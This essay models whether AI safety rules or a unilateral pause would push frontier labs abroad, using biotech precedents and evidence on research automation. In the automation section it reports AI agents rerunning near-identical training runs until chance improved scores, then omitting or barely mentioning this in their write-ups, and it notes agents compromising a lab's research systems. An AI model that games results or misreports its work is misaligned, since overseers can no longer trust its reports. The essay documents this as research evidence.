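| *r*, the rule after moving | 80% still applies from an ally, because the lab still sells to Americans; none applies from China, and Chinese rules cost nothing | 2.0 | 0 |
| *M*, the move | About five weeks' spending | 5 | 5 |
| *P*, lost productivity | Research is worth $10 billion a year; 7% is lost in the ally, half in China | 3.5 | 25 |
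| *C*, lost compute | 5% dearer in the ally; half of it impossible to replace in China | 10 | 100 |
| *K*, lost capital | Ignored | 0 | 0 |
| *A*, lost market access | None from the ally; $10 billion of profit a year from China | 0 | 50 |

Moving to the ally would save the lab $0.5 billion and cost it $18.5 billion, while moving to China would save $2.5 billion and cost $180 billion. The rule costs the lab so little that the exact figures hardly matter. Even if the lab lost no staff, compute or customers, *M* alone would be ten times the saving from moving to the ally and twice the saving from moving to China.

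The result depends much more on whether the rule follows the product. If 80 percent of the rule still applied after the move, it would have to cost 37 percent of spending before moving to the ally paid off, compared with 7.4 percent if none of it applied. Alexander conceded that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and on these assumptions a rule that cost 10 percent and covered only work done in the United States would make the ally attractive. Moving to China still wouldn't pay off unless the rule cost 72 percent of spending.

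### If the rule is a pause

A mandatory pause gives a lab more reason to move because it stops the lab from making its next product. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks.

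Suppose a pause costs the same lab $40 billion in future profit for each year it lasts. The lab can go on selling its existing models, and it can sell Americans anything it trains abroad. Neither the ally nor China pauses. Replacing the lab's compute abroad takes 18 months, which is optimistic given that Abilene took 29. The saving from moving is then

$40 billion × (length of the pause in years − 1.5)

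| Rule | Saving, ally | Cost, ally | Saving, China | Cost, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% rule | $0.5 billion | $18.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $180 billion |
| Two-year pause | $20 billion | $18.5 billion | $20 billion | $180 billion |
| Five-year pause | $140 billion | $18.5 billion | $140 billion | $180 billion |

With a two-year pause, moving to the ally roughly breaks even, because most of the pause is over before the lab regains its computing power. If the pause lasts five years, the gains from moving are more than seven times the costs. The costs would probably be lower than the table assumes, since a lab that isn't allowed to train loses less from disruption. A long pause in one country is therefore the only kind of safety rule that could plausibly drive a lab abroad, though to an ally rather than China.

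The government would be unlikely to leave that escape open. The Sanders-Casar bill would punish attempts to evade the pause with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Moving the banned work to London might well count as such an attempt. The bill would also make it American policy to seek similar restrictions abroad through agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. If an ally joined the pause, moving there would no longer help a lab avoid it. Britain might join, since legislators there have their own bill to ban superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

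Critics also object to the bill's scope. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that some AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, a lab could lose its current sales as well as its next model. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he could accept a temporary pause, even for several years, but opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts.

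A pause would also greatly strengthen the argument about Chinese labs catching up. If they are half a year behind and keep their present pace, a two-year American pause would put them 18 months ahead. They might not keep that pace, because they learn so much from American models. *America First*, a self-described speculative essay, suggests that slowing the American labs alone might slow everyone. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones, for which nobody has good figures yet.

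Many people who want to slow AI development don't want to pause it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for labs to improve their models more slowly without halting training, and thinks the United States would keep its lead if the pacing were coordinated. Parrack (2026) examines that claim in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. A leading American lab has roughly 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. If so, the American lab could slow its research by nearly half and still keep pace with the Chinese one.

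This is a decent argument for slowing down, but it doesn't support a pause, because extra compute doesn't help a lab that is forbidden to train. Parrack also admits that the American lead means little if China can steal model weights or copy models through distillation. Labs are not on course to protect themselves against a determined government, and he says one benefit of slowing down is that it gives them time to fix this.

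The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that the United States can slow down enough by itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, models a rule that would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. In his model, the rule would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two months, with wide uncertainty. That delay would use up a third of a six-month lead if Chinese labs don't wait too. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he considers a deal with China probably necessary.

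Bessent's objection that the Chinese won't pause applies to the Sanders-Casar bill, which would stop American labs before any agreement existed, but it doesn't answer a proposal for both countries to pause together. Alexander mocks the confusion between the two kinds of pause in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a mutual pause and the other keeps attacking a unilateral one.

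A deal looked difficult in late 2026. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's September plan, which also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Later that month, the US and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Within a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

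Lifland proposes that the United States pause first to show Beijing that it is serious, and resume development if Beijing refuses to join. If American labs were six months ahead, negotiators would have about that long to get an answer before Chinese labs caught up.

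## Whether biotechnology research moved when rules tightened

AI safety rules are too new and too light to show how companies would respond to strict ones. Governments have been stricter with biotechnology. Since the 1970s they have halted experiments, blocked a factory and cut off research grants, and enough time has passed to see where the work went.

### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts

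Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. When biologists learned to do this in the early 1970s, some worried that a modified microbe might escape and make people ill. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines for the researchers it funded. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well they could contain an organism.

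Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, the crowded city it shares with MIT. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on certain experiments, according to Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1976). The council later extended the moratorium by three months (The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*). A board of residents then drew up permanent rules. In its report, the board mentioned the fear that qualified researchers would leave but wrote that this "was never an issue in the deliberations" (quoted in Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground*, 2025).

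The Cambridge city council's 1977 *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* banned P4 work and made the NIH guidelines compulsory for all other recombinant DNA work. In some respects it went beyond those guidelines. For example, it required institutions to write a safety manual for a new biohazards committee to review.

Scientists complained, and some experiments moved. Harvard biologists borrowed bench space at MIT and in New York State while they waited for their own laboratory. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who helped found the biotechnology company Biogen, feared the city's rules would delay him, so he cloned genes at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. He returned to Harvard after the experiments. An AI lab that trained a model abroad would be doing much the same, moving one step of its work out of the country.

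Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980, although an investor had warned about the rules. Scheffler found the reasons in the company's internal documents. Its American advisers considered it essential to be near MIT or Harvard, and an executive thought the fight over regulation was finished in Cambridge but might soon start in neighbouring cities. Biogen's inquiry revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978. The company then worked with officials on a new version that also covered manufacturing. It accepted inspections and fees, but objected to having its whole permit reviewed every year.

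Another start-up, the Genetics Institute, planned a laboratory in Somerville, a city next to Cambridge that had no biotechnology rules. About 200 residents turned up to discuss the plan, and the city refused a permit. The company then opened in Boston, which responded to local protests by adopting rules like those in Cambridge. The Boston site had no room for manufacturing, and in 1982 the company moved to Cambridge.

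*Local recombinant DNA ordinance* (Lipson and Chalfen, 2000) reports that more than 40 firms in Cambridge were working with recombinant DNA by 2000. Greater Boston now has the densest biotechnology cluster in the world, and the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) still requires "strict conformity" with the NIH guidelines.

Scheffler argues that the rules helped the industry grow. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), he explains that a bank financing a building wants to know whether the tenant will still have its permits and sewer connection in ten years. That is plausible, but the universities probably mattered much more. Both companies wanted to be within minutes of Harvard or MIT and would have tolerated a lot to stay there.

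California's early companies did avoid rules. Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared regulation elsewhere, and Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. Neither left the Bay Area, and Cetus stayed in Emeryville when the city passed its own rules. Together, these cases are strong evidence against the idea that a strict local rule drives an industry out of a region. They are much weaker evidence that strict rules attract an industry, since the Bay Area became a major biotechnology cluster too.

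### West Germany's gene law

In the 1980s Hoechst, a chemical and drug company, wanted to make human insulin in Frankfurt with genetically modified bacteria. Environmental groups objected, and the dispute drew attention to the lack of binding rules for such plants. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* reports that state officials approved the second stage of the $40 million project and then reversed themselves, a setback that Hoechst's chairman called "terrifying" and "ridiculous".

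In 1989 a court in the state of Hesse ordered Hoechst to stop building a gene technology plant because parliament had not yet specifically allowed the use of the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*. The obstacle was therefore the absence of a law rather than a strict law.

The Genetic Engineering Act of 1990 filled that gap by requiring companies to notify officials or get their consent before working with modified organisms. AICGS (2011), a Washington institute that studies Germany, blames the act for stunting the industry. It says several chemical companies moved their biotechnology research abroad and thousands of entrepreneurs left. The claim about entrepreneurs is hard to believe of a sector it calls "fledgling", but the claim about chemical companies has better support.

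BASF built a $100 million research centre in Worcester, Massachusetts. Bayer announced laboratories in Connecticut and in Berkeley, California, and Henkel chose Santa Rosa, California. The Scientist's *New Biotech Lab to Give BASF US Presence* called this an "exodus".

The timing makes it difficult to blame the act alone. The Scientist dates BASF's decision to go to the United States to 1988, two years before the act passed, although BioWorld says the company chose Worcester in 1990, after the act passed. BASF may have been reacting to public hostility and to the prospect of a law. Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* describes a study of six German drug companies, including BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, between 1980 and 1990. The study found that the protest movement did harm by making it harder for supporters of biotechnology inside the companies to build alliances. The same hostility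 helped to produce the law, so nobody can fully separate the two effects.

BASF also had commercial reasons. Leff reports that it considered Strasbourg, the Netherlands and Japan before choosing the United States, its second-largest market, with $5.6 billion in annual sales. The company had factories there but no research. American science was attractive too. Hoechst had agreed in 1981 to pay about $70 million for a molecular biology department at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, years before its troubles in Frankfurt. Hoechst also built an $18 million neuroscience centre in New Jersey, but The Pharma Letter's *HOECHST BUILDS US NEURO CENTER* (1993) notes that its American arm had been responsible for nervous-system drugs since 1989.

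The companies placed new laboratories abroad but kept most of their existing operations in place. BASF still had 50,000 employees in Germany. It chose Massachusetts, where several cities had their own recombinant DNA rules, so it can't have been trying to avoid regulation altogether. It seems to have wanted predictable rules in a state that already had about 150 biotechnology companies.

Germany relaxed the act in 1993, shortening approval times and dropping some public hearings. Hoechst got permission for its $66.8 million insulin plant the following year (The Pharma Letter's *HOECHST GO-AHEAD FOR GENTECH PLANT* (1994)). By then the American company Eli Lilly had been selling genetically engineered insulin for over a decade. This is an example of displacement, because Hoechst had lost ground to a foreign rival without moving its plant.

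Companies did not move their new laboratories back to Germany after the amendment. Scientists at BASF's Worcester centre helped to develop adalimumab, an arthritis drug that became the world's best-selling medicine under the name Humira. The German case is the strongest support in the history of biotechnology for the claim that strict rules make research move. Even if the gene law was only one of several causes, it probably influenced where rich companies put their next laboratories, and the effect continued after the law was relaxed.

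### BASF and genetically modified crops

The EU must approve each genetically modified crop separately before farmers can plant it. BASF waited about 13 years for permission to sell Amflora, a potato that produces starch for industry. It got permission in 2010, but hardly any farmers planted the potato.

In January 2012 BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. It planned to close sites in Gatersleben, Germany, and Svalöv, Sweden (ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S*, 2012), and expected to cut 140 jobs in Europe (Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations*). This was a real relocation, since the leadership and some of the research moved.

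The move was also a market withdrawal, since BASF stopped developing genetically modified crops meant only for Europe. These included Amflora and a blight-resistant potato, according to the press release reproduced by GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops. BASF kept its European applications for the potatoes open for another year, then dropped them too (BASF (2013)).

In Grainews' *BASF to focus plant biotech work on Americas* (2012), BASF board member Stefan Marcinowski blamed a "lack of acceptance" among most consumers, farmers and politicians. Another executive mentioned regulation too. Amflora found few buyers even after it was approved, so the rules can't have been the whole problem.

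Moving to Raleigh did not exempt BASF from the EU's rules, because a potato designed in North Carolina needs the same approval as one designed in Limburgerhof. The company was following its customers, who were mostly in North and South America, to a place where it was already well established. BASF had done plant science in the area since 1998, and the site had about 780 employees (BASF (2012)). Potato Business' *BASF to concentrate plant biotechnology activities on main markets in America* reports that the company also kept research going in Ghent and Berlin. European rules therefore did not make the research itself impossible.

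A few years earlier, a German trade association made a stronger claim about regulation. In GMWatch's *Seven years lost for genetic engineering* (2005), it says that outdoor trials had fallen by about two-thirds since 1999 and blames the risk of liability under a new German law. But the law can't explain a decline that began years before it. The EU approved no new crops for planting between 1998 and 2004, which gave companies little reason to test any.

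The BASF move gives the relocation claim some support, but only for rules or public attitudes that close a market. Nothing close to that has happened in AI, where American labs have been opening European offices to sell more of their models.

### Embryonic stem cells in the United States

Embryonic stem cells can grow into almost any kind of tissue, but taking them from a human embryo normally destroys the embryo. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal grants for research on these cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still study newer lines with private or state money if they kept that work separate from anything the federal government paid for.

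Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco, who was widely cited as proof of a brain drain, decided to leave before anyone knew what the final rule would be. He announced in mid-July that he would move to Cambridge University in England, and American scientists warned that others could follow (Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001)). Manier (2007), in *A refreshing change of climate*, explains that the NIH had suspended its review of Pedersen's grant application in April, just as an offer arrived from Cambridge. He was responding to political uncertainty and a lost grant.

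Pedersen took a pay cut of about half. Britain gave him £1 million for a new team and had recently passed a law to encourage the field. But a year later, Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes* (2002) reported "no stampede" across the Atlantic. By 2007, Manier thought Bush's policy had never driven away much American talent. Pedersen returned to the United States in 2018, according to the Cambridge Stem Cell Institute's *Announcement of Roger Pedersen*.

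More scientists considered moving than moved. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) reports survey responses from 365 American stem cell scientists and 1,029 other biomedical researchers about their plans. Among laboratory heads, 34 percent of the stem cell scientists said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21 percent of the others. Stem cell scientists in states with restrictive laws were especially likely to say so. They were also 5.3 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have had a job offer from abroad, according to an article by Levine quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006).

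These are plans and offers rather than actual moves. Only about a third of the stem cell scientists Levine contacted replied, and those who disliked the policy may have been more likely to reply. Records of where such scientists published show no clear rise in moves abroad after 2001.

Levine also asked what would matter most in a decision to move. Among laboratory heads, 37 percent chose the strength of the network of collaborators, and only 15 percent chose state funding for stem cell research. This fits economists' findings on agglomeration. In a later study, *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, Levine found that permissive policies made a country more attractive, but that China appealed mostly to members of the Chinese diaspora.

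American research suffered even though few people left. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells, to measure how much work built on those discoveries. To estimate what would have happened without the policy, they did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had also pioneered that field in 1998, but it faced no new restrictions.

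American output was about 51 percent below the expected level in 2001, 59 percent below it in 2002–03 and 29 percent below it in 2004–07. If the expected output had been the same every year, the loss over the seven years would be

0.51 + (2 × 0.59) + (4 × 0.29) ≈ 2.9 years of work

By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. *An international gap in human ES cell research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) found a similar early decline by counting stem cell papers directly.

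Furman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the rule's effect from that of the uncertainty that came before it. Their method also can't show where the missing work went, and some of it may never have been done anywhere. Pedersen described an "invisible brain drain" of young researchers who told him they had picked a less controversial field.

The recovery came mainly from scientists who found ways around the limit. Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere did not. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but held up well afterwards, probably because the foreign partners had easier access to cells and money.

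In November 2004, California's voters approved Proposition 71, which provided $3 billion for stem cell research. Pedersen's departure had become part of the argument for it (Vaughan 2012). Lawsuits held up the money, and the state didn't make its first grants, worth $12.1 million, until April 2006. The national recovery had begun two years earlier, so California's money can't have started it. The promise of money did help California recruit. In Levine's survey, 34 percent of job offers to stem cell scientists were for positions in California, compared with 11 percent of offers to other biomedical researchers.

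This episode is evidence against the relocation claim, but it also suggests that a rule can do harm even if nobody leaves. A limit on funding, without a ban on the research, was enough to set the country back several years relative to others.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Case | Kind of rule | Could moving the research avoid it? | What moved | Relocation claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
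| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge | Temporary ban, then permits | Yes | A few experiments | Against |
| Genetic engineering, West Germany | Court-ordered halt, then licences | Yes | New laboratories | For |
| Modified crops, EU | Approval of each product | No | A headquarters and some research | Partly for |
| Embryonic stem cells, US | Limit on federal grants | Yes | Very few scientists | Against |
| Frontier AI, EU and California | Mostly testing and reporting | No, if the lab still sells there | No research staff, as far as anyone knows | Weakly against |

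Biologists could move their equipment far more easily than a frontier lab could. Gilbert needed a secure room and some bacteria. BASF's Worcester centre cost $100 million, or about $250 million in today's money, while the Abilene data centre cost more than a hundred times as much. This difference matters most if a rule covers training itself, because the lab then has to find computing power elsewhere.

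The teams were smaller too. Pedersen was deciding only for himself, and BASF's crop decision eliminated 140 jobs in Europe, whereas Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees. Drug companies also had more time. A new medicine takes about ten years to develop and is then protected by a patent, so BASF could wait for construction in Worcester to finish. A frontier lab that lost a year would probably fall behind its rivals.

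Limits on public funding would hardly affect the leading labs, because investors and customers pay for their research. The stem cell policy is therefore a poor guide to how a safety rule would affect OpenAI, though it may be a better guide for university researchers who rely on public money for compute.

The German case is the most relevant because the gene law covered how companies did their research. BASF could invent a drug in Worcester and still sell it in Germany, so moving the work avoided the rule. A lab that wants to keep its customers can't avoid SB 53 or the EU's AI Act by moving. But moving could avoid the cap on recursive self-improvement that Governor Newsom's office has recommended, if the cap applied only to work done in California. If labs responded as the German companies did, they would probably keep most of their existing staff in San Francisco and open their next research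 site in another state.

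## Whether automating AI research would make labs easier to move

A lab that opened its next research site in another state would have to find people to work there. This would matter less if AI systems did most of the research. They already do much of the routine work at the leading labs, but people still choose the problems and decide when an approach has failed.

### What AI systems do in a lab's research

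A researcher comes up with an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiment, analyses the result and decides what to try next. Labs now hand much of the middle of this process to agents, AI systems that can work on a task for hours. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day its research staff worked in mid-August 2026. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

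Running time is a poor measure of useful work, though. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, which are similarly uneven. Agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

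*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI agents could invent a new method for post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. It compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

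On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. At equal training time it achieved 15 percent, and even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups or left it out. Newer models that probably had the human method in their training data still did not match it.

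Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions from two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

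The agents started with ideas much like the human authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

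These tests cover only three research problems, and Kirgis and colleagues' graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The models tested are also no longer the newest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has since tried both models on tasks from its own staff's work, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee. A lab that moved in late 2026 and lost its senior researchers could not have replaced them with agents.

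### How much faster research has become

OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before post-training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

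AI may not have caused most of this. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research at once, with plenty of unused compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the test text was a small sample and that a change in how models split text into pieces may have distorted the trend. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems.

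METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure AI's contribution more directly. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

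Public records show less of a speedup. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) followed seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including two in training small AI models, and found no clear acceleration by August. The gains may be real but concentrated in labs that can afford thousands of agents. If so, access to many chips is becoming more important to research, which directly affects whether a lab can move.

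### A simple model of research output

Economists use production functions to describe how output depends on inputs. A simple one for AI research is

*Q* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

with *L* = *gH* + *D* and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

- *Q* is research output, and *E* is the compute available for experiments.
- *L* is all the labour that goes into research. *H* is the work of people, and *D* is the work of AI agents.
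- *g* is people's productivity. It equals 1 in a large cluster and less elsewhere.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If experiments become 1 percent dearer relative to labour, σ is the percentage by which the lab raises its ratio of labour to compute.

When σ is well above 1, a lab short of chips can make up for it by thinking harder about which experiments to run. When σ is near zero, the lab needs labour and compute in almost fixed proportions, so extra researchers add very little without extra chips.

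Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave 2.58. A second version, which accounted for useful experiments getting bigger as frontier models do, gave −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, so this is effectively an estimate of about zero. The data cover only four labs and mostly predate useful agents.

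According to Moretti's study of inventors, moving to a cluster a tenth the size would reduce *g* to 0.86. For a lab with *H* and *E* both equal to 1 and no agents, total labour would fall by 14 percent. With OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday, it would fall from 4.1 to 3.96, or about 3 percent.

The lab might also lose half its compute. Agents run on chips too, so this would halve *D* as well as *E*. The table shows how much research output the lab would lose in each case, using 0.1 for the low value of σ.

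| What the lab loses | High case (σ = 2.58) | Low case (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster, with no agents | 7% | 9% |
| The cluster, with agents | 2% | almost nothing |
| Half its compute, with no agents | 27% | 46% |
| Half its compute, with agents | 42% | 50% |

Agents make the cluster less valuable in both columns. In the high case, labour still matters a great deal, but people supply only a quarter of it. In the low case, the lab has more labour than its chips can use, so losing some has no effect. Agents also make compute harder to give up in both columns, but more so in the high case, because a lab that could once have made up for missing chips with clever people now relies on labour that itself needs chips.

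The weakest assumption is that a day of an agent's work can replace a day of a researcher's. If every project has to wait for a person to judge whether it is working, people limit the whole lab's output, and a 14 percent loss of their productivity could reduce that output by up to 14 percent. That is more than the cluster was worth before agents. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

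Most of the failures Kirgis and colleagues found were in judgement, so this version is more realistic for now. *P*, the productivity a lab would lose by moving, has therefore probably not fallen much yet. It would fall quickly if agents learned to recognise a bad research direction.

### Why labs could become easier to move

A lab that needed fewer people would have fewer to persuade to move. If it had to pay each employee $5 million to go abroad, moving a staff of 5,300, like Anthropic's, would cost $26.5 billion, while moving 500 people would cost $2.5 billion. A smaller staff would also need fewer visas and could keep a plan secret for longer, which weakens Redwood's argument that too many employees would have to know about it.

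Labs show little sign of shrinking. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold while agents took over much of its coding. If research costs less, labs may attempt more of it.

Second, some of the tacit knowledge that Gilson described, which used to move only with people, now seems to be available from agents. OpenAI reports that its researchers post fewer requests for technical help on a main internal channel. It also reports that fewer people attend sessions where teams help colleagues fix their experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. If an agent can give the advice that once came from an experienced colleague, a lab can take that advice anywhere by copying the model's weights and the internal documents the agent uses.

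Training data are just as easy to copy, and they may account for more of a lab's advantage than its algorithms do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the threshold in California's law, so the relative gains at the frontier could be quite different.

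Agents also suit the remote work that labs already do, because a researcher in London can direct agents running in a Texas data centre as easily as one in San Francisco can. This makes it easier for labs to spread staff abroad, but not to move their data centres.

### Why they could become harder to move

An agent that costs $7,000 a day costs $1.75 million over 250 working days. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 a day, or nearly $6 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than what it charges customers, but the chips these researchers use may still cost more than employing them. A lab in that position will put power and chips first when choosing its location.

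In the earlier example of a $50 billion lab moving to an allied country, *P* was $3.5 billion over five years and *C*, the extra cost of compute, was $10 billion. If agents cut *P* by two-thirds, as in the high case, the move would cost about $2.3 billion less. A 23 percent rise in the lab's compute spending would cancel that saving, and OpenAI's compute spending was on course to triple between 2025 and 2026. More compute also means more outside money, most of which is American, so *K* is likely to rise as well.

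Labs also lose more progress now when their work is interrupted. Shipping and reinstalling a lab's chips could leave them idle for three months. At the pace METR found after February 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.039 in three months, a drop that would have taken nearly two years at the old pace. The recent pace may not last, but a lab that expected it to would be very reluctant to stop work.

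Security requirements tie research to particular machines. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with heavy restrictions. In August it found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it required researchers to use the model only in more secure environments. A lab that moved would have to build facilities of the same standard before it could safely bring its best model. Its government will also care more about where the weights are as models become more capable, and the US government has already shown that it can restrict a named model within hours.

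OpenAI's August restrictions also suggest that a lab may use its chips for other work instead of moving. In the following week, the computing it devoted to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59 percent, but growth in other models' share of the chips offset about 85 percent of the drop. A lab facing a cap on one kind of research could likewise keep its chips where they are and use them for work the cap does not cover. But this was a single week under the company's own rules, and the figures imply that Astra had been using only about a quarter of the chips involved. A cap on all frontier research would leave a lab far fewer other uses for its chips.

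### A small team that leaves

A handful of people could leave much more easily than a whole lab. Suppose 20 researchers went abroad with a copy of their employer's best model. If each used $23,000 of agent time every day, the bill would be

20 × $23,000 × 365 ≈ $168 million a year

which is less than a tenth of what Mistral raised in September 2025. The team could therefore afford a great deal of AI labour. It could not afford to train a successor on the scale of the lab it had left.

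How much this would hold the team back depends on σ. If the team had a tenth of the old lab's labour (people and agents) but only a hundredth of its compute for experiments, it would produce about 7 percent of the lab's research output in the high case and about 1 percent in the low case. Seven percent would be remarkable for 20 people, but it would not be enough to keep up with the frontier.

Copying the weights would also be theft. Any large cloud company that hosted the stolen model would risk a lawsuit or criminal charges, so the team would need a host that did not fear American law. A government with its own chips is the most likely beneficiary, and a stolen model could be worth far more to it than to a start-up.

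Researchers who leave a lab with only what they remember can join or start a competitor at once in California, and they can rent agents from any lab that sells to them. But they may take less know-how with them than Anthropic's founders took from OpenAI. As more know-how comes from a lab's private models, datasets and records, more of it stays behind when someone resigns. Automation could therefore make it easier for a whole company to move, while making its former employees less of a competitive threat.

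In either case the original lab has not moved, and a safety rule at home would still bind it. The new team would count as displacement if the rule had caused it to leave, but that would be hard to tell because small teams already have other reasons to leave, including money and disagreements over research.

### What to watch for

The most informative sign would be a lab reaching the frontier with a few hundred people, far from San Francisco and London, because it had plenty of chips. DeepSeek came close in January 2025, but it relied on human researchers and learned from others' published work. A similar success built mainly on AI agents would show that labs no longer need to be near talent clusters, and it would make countries with spare electricity much more attractive to any lab facing a strict rule.

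Staff numbers and pay would be an earlier sign. If agents were replacing researchers, labs would stop adding researchers while their compute kept growing, and would no longer pay extra to hire in the Bay Area. If human judgement were the bottleneck, labs would pay even more for the few people who had it, and where those people wanted to live would matter more than it does today.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models. If the original authors began to accept the agents' papers, judgement would no longer be a clear obstacle. To estimate σ, economists would need the labs to publish how their research output changed when they suddenly gained or lost compute. OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 created one such case. The company has published how it used its chips in those weeks, but not how much research progress it lost.
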